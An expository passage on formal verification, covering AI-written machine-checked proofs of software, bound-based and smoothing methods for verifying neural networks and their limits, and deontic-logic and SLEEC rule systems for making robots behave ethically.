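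A larger omission is that the theorem doesn't rule out wrong answers. A parser that never crashed would satisfy it even if it read 1.5 as 15. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs of this kind, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely notice these bugs. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

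Claude proved stronger properties for two programs. It showed that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of CPython, the standard implementation. CPython has no official formal description, so the researchers could only test whether the one they used was accurate. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining 850 or so as known edge cases.

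The published material includes specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so 239 is only the number of successes, and how often Claude failed is hard to tell. The released proofs are for programs that needed no changes to their code. Anthropic has invited others to check the proofs, and outside researchers have begun to build on them. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment a program runs in, thanks Anthropic and Theorem for the proofs and has released its own verification challenges.

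### An x86 program from start to exit

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a Lean proof about a 64-bit x86 program as part of a joint project with V12. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) believes it is the first published proof to follow such a program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including the usual Linux C library, glibc. Work began in mid-September, with experts guiding leading AI models.

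The C library accounts for much of the difficulty. Anthropic and Theorem had used musl, a simpler alternative to glibc. Before a plain C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. One routine that runs during this start-up, which compares two strings, takes 14 instructions in musl, including 4 jumps. The glibc version that Zellic had to verify takes 316, including 45 jumps, because programmers have tuned it by hand for recent processors.

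The proof covers every run, but on several assumptions:

- The processor is the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine.
- Linux never refuses a request for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- The user has not changed glibc's optional settings.
- The block of helper code that Linux places in every process is either absent or the version on Zellic's test system.

The theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, though it limits what the program may print or otherwise do before then. Once the program reaches its own code, it must end in the specified way. Like Anthropic's model, Zellic's allows only one thread and requires libraries to be built into the program. Anthropic's result is therefore much broader, but Zellic's is closer to the machines people use.

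AI-written proofs can cover secrecy as well as freedom from crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, down to machine instructions. The agents verified a small test harness for messages between two people. The result does not cover the whole of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

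### Is the specification now the hard part?

Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that as proofs became automatic, the main challenge would be defining what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus wrote in September 2026 that this had happened. Their company sells such work, but they give good reasons. For example, before anyone can verify a queue that several threads share, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations are atomic, and whether the program can run out of memory. Each choice leads to a different theorem, so these decisions can't be left to the prover.

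AI can also write the specification and the system model, but it often gets them wrong. In SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database whose servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on their data. Tolmach and Klaus report that Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept a server's old votes after the server had changed its vote, whereas the real program overwrites them. Nearly 100% of the specifications from the leading AI models were grammatical, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code.

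An inaccurate formal model of a program can still be useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe part of Anthropic's software in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes. A programmer can confirm each bug in the real code even if the model that led to it is inaccurate, but a claim that no bugs remain depends on the whole model being right. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) similarly argues that people can check a bug report for themselves but find it much harder to check the definitions behind a proof.

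The biggest successes of 2026 mostly avoided the problem by basing their specifications on existing material. Anthropic and Theorem used fuzz tests and, for zlib, a published standard. Theorem's *lf-lean*, which translated a textbook from Rocq into Lean, used existing source code. A program produced the theorem that each translation had to satisfy. AI then translated and proved all 1,276 statements with about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years without AI.

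A specification can be borrowed when the correct behavior is already recorded, as it is for a translation, an optimization or a standard file format. For new software, someone has to work out what it should do, and AI has so far saved much less of that effort. One blockchain's developers wanted to prove that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. In July 2025 the proof took them four person-weeks by hand, and category.xyz now guesses, without having measured it, that AI agents could do over 95% of the proof work. The developers would still have to decide that solvency was the property that mattered and describe their system correctly.

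Some proofs are still difficult. Claude could not prove some of the fuzz-test theorems, although their specifications were ready, and Zellic needed experts as well as AI for one small class of x86 programs. The specification is now the main difficulty for programs of moderate size whose behavior is hard to define, but the proof can still be the obstacle for large or highly optimized programs.

### Proofs that nobody reads

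Reading 180 million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 17 years. Mathematical proofs have grown in the same way. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days.

In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a famous paper against program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for program proofs because they are long and dull. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the paper at a time when engineers are enthusiastic about verification, partly because AI agents now write programs that no person fully understands.

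They were right that people would not read the proofs, but this no longer matters much for the validity of the steps, because a kernel checks every line. Leip considers it an advantage that the proofs can grow with the program while people review only the checker, the model of the processor and the much shorter theorem. However, anyone who wants to confirm the result of a long proof needs enough computing power to check it again, as Xena reports for Fermat's Last Theorem.

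Readers also used to notice when a theorem was trivial or assumed too much, which a kernel does not check. Keles argues that people took "verified" seriously for CompCert and seL4 because researchers had staked their reputations on those systems, and others had reviewed them extensively and built on them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than the same few experts can review.

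He therefore wants people to name the properties proved and everything the proof relies on, instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both listed such limits in their announcements, but headlines tend to omit them. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude verified 123 open-source libraries, but most of the 180 million lines prove that 239 small test programs will not crash.

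## What can be proved about a neural network

A verified compiler, operating-system kernel and processor can guarantee that a computer multiplies a neural network's weights and inputs correctly. They guarantee nothing about whether the answer is any good. The program that runs a simple network is short and mostly repeats one operation:

```
next layer = ReLU(W · this layer + b)        where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
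```

The numbers in W and b come from training, and they determine what the network does. Changing these numbers can make a network that recognizes stop signs miss every one, even though the code is the same and every theorem about the code is still true.

A proof about the network's behavior therefore has to include the weights in the system model. All the weights can be read, but people cannot easily reason about them. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proof assistants do not help here because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts to state lemmas about.

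### Input-output properties and local robustness

Let f be the function that the network computes. An input-output property has a set of inputs X and a condition ψ on the output:

```
for every x in X:   ψ(f(x))
```

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. It requires the network to give the same class to every input close to a particular input x:

```
for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i:   class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))
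```

For an image with color values between 0 and 1, ε = 1/255 allows every value to change by up to one step on the usual 8-bit scale. Changes too small for people to notice can make an ordinary classifier give a different answer, so it is useful to prove that no change within ε does. But the proof covers only images within ε of one particular image, and the formula does not require the class to be right, so a network that classifies every image as a cat would satisfy it.

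### A network small enough to verify by hand

This network has one input and two ReLUs:

```
y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)        for x between −1 and 1
```

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1. Interval bound propagation works forward through the network, as interval analysis does for programs. Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], the first ReLU's output does too. The second ReLU's output lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives a lowest value of 0 − 1 and a highest value of 2 − 0, so y lies in [−1, 2]. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove the property. In fact y cannot reach 2, because x would have to be 1 in the first ReLU and at most 0 in the second.

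Such errors can grow quickly with depth. In one experiment in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), using intervals for some intermediate steps shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

We can tighten the bound by splitting the inputs at x = 0. In the left half, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x + 1, which is at most 1. In the right half, interval arithmetic alone still gives an upper bound of 2, but if we keep the expressions in x, we get y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

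Each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, and 300 of them could give 2^300, or about 10^90. Linear relaxation avoids many of these splits by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines:

```
λ·x  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2        for x in [−1, 1] and any λ from 0 to 1
```

The first ReLU needs no relaxation because x + 1 is never negative here. Using the lower line for the second gives:

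```
y  ≤  x + 1 − λ·x  =  1 + (1 − λ)·x
```

With λ = 0 this proves only that y ≤ 2, but with λ = 1 it proves that y ≤ 1, without any split. Larger networks have many such slopes to choose, and verifiers improve them step by step with the same kind of method used to train networks.

Relaxation alone can give bounds that are too loose. If the first ReLU is ReLU(x + 0.5) instead, the true maximum of y is 0.5, but relaxation with the best slope proves only that y is at most 0.75. Splitting at x = 0 and relaxing again gives a bound of 0.5 in both halves. Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds, sets aside every region where they prove the property, splits the remaining regions and repeats. A verifier that only relaxes is sound but incomplete. Splitting can make it complete, though it may run out of time.

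### Why some networks are hard to verify

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning logical formulas into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, this small network computes "a or b or c":

```
clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))
```

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, otherwise 0. "Not a" is 1 − a. To represent a formula with n clauses, we add up the outputs of n such networks and ask whether the total can reach n. It can exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every SAT problem quickly. As with SAT, many practical cases are much easier than the worst ones.

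### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier design stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. The engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

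Reluplex is an SMT solver with special rules for ReLUs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, tries to fix the inconsistency, and splits into cases only if the same ReLU repeatedly needs fixing. It proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It was also used to check a property of the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It proved this property for 41 networks in a total of about four and a half days and timed out on the other four.

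It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, confirming a problem already seen in simulations. In another case the specification was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The behavior was acceptable because the networks were meant to favor repeating their previous advice. None of the properties covered whether aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how aircraft move.

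### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

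The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
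| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify unless we also know how much the input may vary. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly. The transformer benchmark also excludes easy cases. These differences help explain the success on VGG16, even though it is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers.

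The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Any verifier is part of the trusted base, whoever wrote it. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner in one case, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark cannot show whether those proofs were right, because its designers had removed the images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check, as Storm does for probabilities.

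### Rounding errors

The hand calculation used real numbers, but computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, even the order of additions matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

Near 100 million, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors could therefore make it unsound. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that refuted a complete verifier's claims of robustness, and to build networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

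Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this if the network itself runs with rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the same network may add numbers in a different order on different hardware. An attacker could design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly in a particular deployment. Verifying such a network only in exact arithmetic would repeat the binary-search mistake. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, but the bounds must cover every order of operations that the deployed system might use.

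In the 2026 competition, a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if it exactly violated the property when the organizers ran the network in one fixed environment. This made the results reproducible, but a borderline case could still give a different result in another environment.

### Adding random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the most common class appears with probability p, which is more than one half. The answer then stays the same for every input within this distance of the original:

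```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The formula works because the cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with its old position after a small change to the input, so the most common class cannot lose much of its share. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. If we spread a change of that size evenly over the 3,072 values in a small color image, each value changes by about 5/255.

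The probability p has to be estimated from samples, as in statistical model checking. If the network assigns the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ. A much larger radius requires more noise, which also makes the images harder to recognize.

The method works on any network that is practical to run thousands of times per input. But the guarantee applies only to the majority vote of those runs, so a tiny change to the input may still change the original network's answer. Text needs a different kind of noise, such as randomly deleting words, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

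### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism, which determines how much each word influences the others, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. If a and b both lie in [−1, 1], a bound that treats them separately can only place their product in [−1, 1], even if a and b are always equal and the product is therefore never negative. Huang, Wei and colleagues developed more precise linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

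Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a related method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They asked whether an attention head, one of the units that carry out attention, keeps focusing on the same word when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Earlier researchers had given two heads in the first layer the same label because both seemed to detect repeated words. For the smallest changes, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its focus on all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head on only one sentence.

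Each of these certificates covers only one sentence, because even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 in each number are only 3–7% of the change needed to swap a word for its nearest neighbor. Beyond the first layer, the method also estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so its results there are good evidence but not proofs.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

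Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of the learned algorithm to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers.

If a model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input, one could prove its accuracy by running it on all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. If someone discovers that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, a proof can instead check how strongly attention favors the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and whether that is enough for the copying to work. This takes far fewer steps, but it usually proves a lower accuracy than the model has.

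Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of a network makes proofs about it shorter, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights perfectly, and the differences have no pattern that a proof can use. A hundred differences of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 1. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

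Later work has mostly stayed with narrow tasks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and uses a solver to check claims about it, such as whether it computes a given function. The checks cover a finite set of inputs chosen in advance.

### The size of frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion, or roughly 7,000 times as many.

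Memory is one difficulty because, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, standard verifiers have to fit a network's weights and the matrices for its bounds on a single graphics processor. By dividing the weights between two processors, they reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights. More processors would help with storage but would not stop bounds from loosening with depth or the number of cases from growing exponentially.

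The inputs also vary far more than in the competition. A language model takes tokens as input, which are words and word fragments. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible sequences of only 20 tokens. A chatbot also feeds each token it produces back in as input, often for thousands of steps, so a useful proof would have to cover every possible continuation.

### No formula for honesty

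Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a specification. For ACAS Xu, each input was a physical measurement, and engineers could compare the advice with a table. Nobody has a formal definition of honesty or harmlessness that could serve as ψ.

Proving local robustness does not show that a model is honest or harmless. A model that answers "Sydney" to every phrasing of a question about Australia's capital is robust but wrong. If honesty means saying only what is true, the specification needs a formal account of the facts. If it means saying what the model believes, the specification must define which patterns inside the network count as beliefs. Harm depends on what happens after the model answers. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about drug doses, and the same answer could help both, so no condition on the question and answer alone can distinguish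 the two cases.

A verified property can be far from the one people want, as in the competition's sentence classifiers. Some of them detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the small classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. The property failed in 662 of the 1,080 cases, some of which involved medical questions. Where it held, the proof did not cover the language model or show that the chatbot would answer truthfully.

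A second network can also serve as the specification. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the second network misjudges distances, the theorem can be true even though the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance. A network trained to recognize harmful answers would have the same weakness if it were used as a specification.

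### Training networks for verification, or replacing them

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective, which favors weights for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues describe some of the best results so far on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% correctly. Certified training can therefore produce useful guarantees for small networks, but with a large loss of accuracy, and only for a property that someone can already write down.

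A more radical reply is to stop deploying the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark urges people to stop assuming that they will automatically deploy powerful neural networks. Instead, a network could learn a task, and people or other AI systems could extract an ordinary program from it and prove that program correct. Nobody would have to prove that the program matches the network, just as nobody has to trust the software that searches for a proof.

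Replacing a network with a verified program works when the task has a short program and a clear specification. A network that finds the largest of four numbers is easy to replace. The AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs take the same approach. But for decades people failed to write good programs by hand for recognizing everyday objects or holding a conversation. A program extracted from a network that does these tasks may be a trillion weights in another notation.

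Extraction could remove the problem of scale for some tasks, but even a short extracted program would need a specification. A program that gives medical advice is therefore no easier to prove honest than a network that gives it. For such tasks, the network will probably stay in use, and people will have to check or restrict its outputs while it runs.

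## Ethical rules written in logic

Nobody can write a formula for harmlessness that covers everything a chatbot might say, but a rule for one machine in one setting can be much simpler. For example, a hospital might require that its robot never withhold pain relief to save money. For about twenty years, some researchers have tried to state such rules in logic and prove that a machine's decisions follow them.

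### Obligation, permission and a late delivery

Deontic logic extends ordinary logic with an operator O for "it ought to be the case that". The operators for permission and prohibition follow from it:

```
O p            p is obligatory
P p = ¬O ¬p    p is permitted
F p = O ¬p     p is forbidden
```

The standard version has a rule that anything provable is obligatory, and two axioms:

```
O(p → q) → (O p → O q)     obligations carry over to what they imply
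O p → ¬O ¬p                nothing is both obligatory and forbidden
```

These look harmless, but in 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they go wrong when somebody breaks a rule. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a medicine by eight o'clock. Let d mean that it delivers on time and a that it alerts a nurse:

```
1.  O d            the robot ought to deliver on time
2.  O(d → ¬a)      it ought to be that if it delivers on time, it does not alert the nurse
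3.  ¬d → O a       if it does not deliver on time, it ought to alert the nurse
4.  ¬d             it does not deliver on time
```

Lines 1 and 2 give O ¬a by the first axiom, and lines 3 and 4 give O a. The second axiom rules out having both, so the lines are contradictory, although a nurse would see no contradiction in them. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that acted on whatever it derived from these lines could derive permission to do anything.

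The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses the quick repairs. Dropping the second axiom leaves the robot obliged both to alert the nurse and not to, and in logics of this kind one such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬d → a) removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from line 1 alone. Line 1 also implies "it ought to be that if the robot is late, it locks the ward", so the new formula no longer expresses a duty to alert anyone.

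José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish ideal from actual obligations. Ideally, the robot delivers on time and leaves the nurse alone, but once it is bound to be late, its actual obligation is to alert her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that the two obligations seem to differ only in when they apply. If so, the robot's duty to deliver could simply end at eight, when its duty to alert the nurse begins. But some versions of the paradox involve no passage of time and need a different solution.

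### Acting only on proven permission

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible. People choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic. They add general truths about time and action, and local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then looks for a proof that the code permits a proposed action. If the prover can't settle the question, the robot stops and people take over the reasoning.

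Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain, whose medication is expensive. The researchers labelled the outcome in which both patients receive proper care as the best, and asked a prover which of four codes guarantees it:

| Code | First robot | Second robot | Best outcome guaranteed? |
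|---|---|---|---|
| A | Must end life support | No rule | No |
| B | No rule | Must not delay pain relief | No |
| C | Must end life support | Must delay pain relief | No |
| D | Must not end life support | Must not delay pain relief | Yes |

Code B fails only because it has no rule for the first robot. The proof for code D assumes that the robots fulfil their strictest obligations, so it is a proof about the code and not about the robots' software. It also depends on how the outcomes are labelled. An administrator who cared only about costs and transplants could label them differently, and the same prover would then select code C.

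Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their robots need a logic that can handle Chisholm's paradox, because people will break rules even if robots don't. They also accept that the method is useless where nobody can state an ethical code, and they advise against deploying robots in such situations when lives are at stake. A robot that stops to consult people may also delay the medication it is supposed to deliver.

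### A governor for lethal force

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the idea of an ethical governor, which evaluates a machine's plan before the machine carries it out. Arkin's team built a prototype for a simulated armed drone. It was an early kind of shield, placed between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires. It lets an attack through only if three conditions hold:

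1. The attack violates no active prohibition from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.
2. At least one active rule requires the attack.
3. Some choice of weapon and release point keeps the expected collateral damage within a limit, which rises with the target's military importance. The governor picks the least destructive choice it finds.

In one simulation, the drone's controller proposed attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the limits on damage were invented for the demonstration.

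Nobody proved any properties of this prototype, and its logic worked only with statements that other software supplied, such as "the target has been identified". Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians accurately enough. If the sensors could not, the governor could follow every rule and still approve an attack on civilians.

### Choosing the least bad plan

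The governor can always fall back on not firing, but an aircraft whose brakes have failed may have no harmless option. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program that picks the least unethical plan available to an unmanned aircraft. The program normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or the one it tried isn't working, it gets alternatives from a separate planner. The planner labels each alternative with the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern has a rank. The program compares the plans by their worst violations first, then by the less serious ones.

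The researchers worked out three cases with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot. Higher numbers are worse:

| Emergency | Options and the ranks of the concerns at risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail before take-off | Left, over runway lights: 1, 2. Right, towards a member of staff: 1, 3. Straight on, towards a manned aircraft: 4 | Left |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Left, against the rules: 2. Return to base: 4. Emergency landing: 2, 3, 4 | Left, then return to base when that fails too |
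| Fuel runs low | Empty public road: 2, 4. Field with power lines: 1, 2, 3, 4. Field with people: 2, 5 | Road |

They formally verified only the second case. A model checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that every plan could succeed or fail in any order. For each of the four concerns c, it proved a property of this form:

```
□ ( the agent believes its chosen plan risks c
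      → the agent believes every untried plan risks c or something at least as serious )
```

Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. In 2016 the same four researchers published a longer journal article on the method. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an emergency landing from that article, with four possible sites. The model checker checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

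These are real theorems about a program's choices, but they take the ranks as given. The printed program for the brake failure lists its ranks in reverse, with damage to the unmanned aircraft as the worst violation and a collision with a manned aircraft as the mildest. This is probably a slip, since the text gives the order in the table. An aircraft that followed the listing would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, yet it would still always choose the least bad plan according to its policy.

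### Rules for a care robot

A more recent approach uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, without trying to rank everything that matters. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users write them together in a restricted language close to English.

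Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the process with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. With the names simplified, two of its rules are:

```
when SmokeAlarm then CallForHelp within 2 minutes

when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
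    unless (not personAgrees) then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes
```

Each rule seems sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the second rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the first rule requires a call by 12:03, and the robot can't obey both. One tool finds such conflicts by translating pairs of rules into a form that a model checker can explore. Another translates the whole set into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events satisfies it. The second tool also checks for rules that permit something people want to prevent, or that block something the robot must be able to do.

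It found a fault of the last kind here. An unconscious person cannot consent, so the robot could never call for help when it was needed most. The researchers limited the ban to responsive people. The robot must therefore be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction.

To resolve the conflict with the smoke alarm, they suggested cutting the ban from four minutes to one. This works, but a refusal then holds for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have respected the person's wishes for longer. A solver can confirm that either repair removes the conflict, but people have to decide which is better.

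Such faults are common. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports nine case studies, ranging from care robots to drones that detect diseased trees. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the checks found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message. The conflict is between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy, so rewording the rules would not resolve it.

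Even the word "unless" can be hard to express in logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them anyway if the user is highly distressed. Earlier formal versions treated "unless" as "or", which gives inconsistent results when one exception follows another. The paper instead treats the exceptions as an ordered chain, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

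Once the rules are consistent, a model checker can test whether a model of the robot follows them. In the example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal when the person fell. The robot finished part of that task before calling for help, which it did after five minutes instead of four. The designers would have to let it interrupt its work sooner.

### False beliefs and wrong rules

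*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* shows that the agent controlling an unmanned aircraft never carries out a plan it "knows" is unethical unless it has no ethical plan. If the planner misses a cyclist and labels the road as empty, the aircraft could land there and the theorem would still hold. The trusted base therefore includes the sensors and the planner's labels as well as the ethical policy.

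The rules can also be wrong in ways that the people who write them don't notice. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. Its designers used the principle of double effect, a doctrine with Catholic roots that forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. They assigned a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity. People needed light to see their way out, so turning the lights on counted as a bad effect used as a means to safety. The system therefore classified the evacuation as impermissible, although its total value was positive.

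The designers could not agree on a solution at first. They now lean towards treating electricity consumption as a separate effect of having the lights on, so that the consumption would no longer be a means of escape. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough, because many of them would have approved this model without seeing its consequences.

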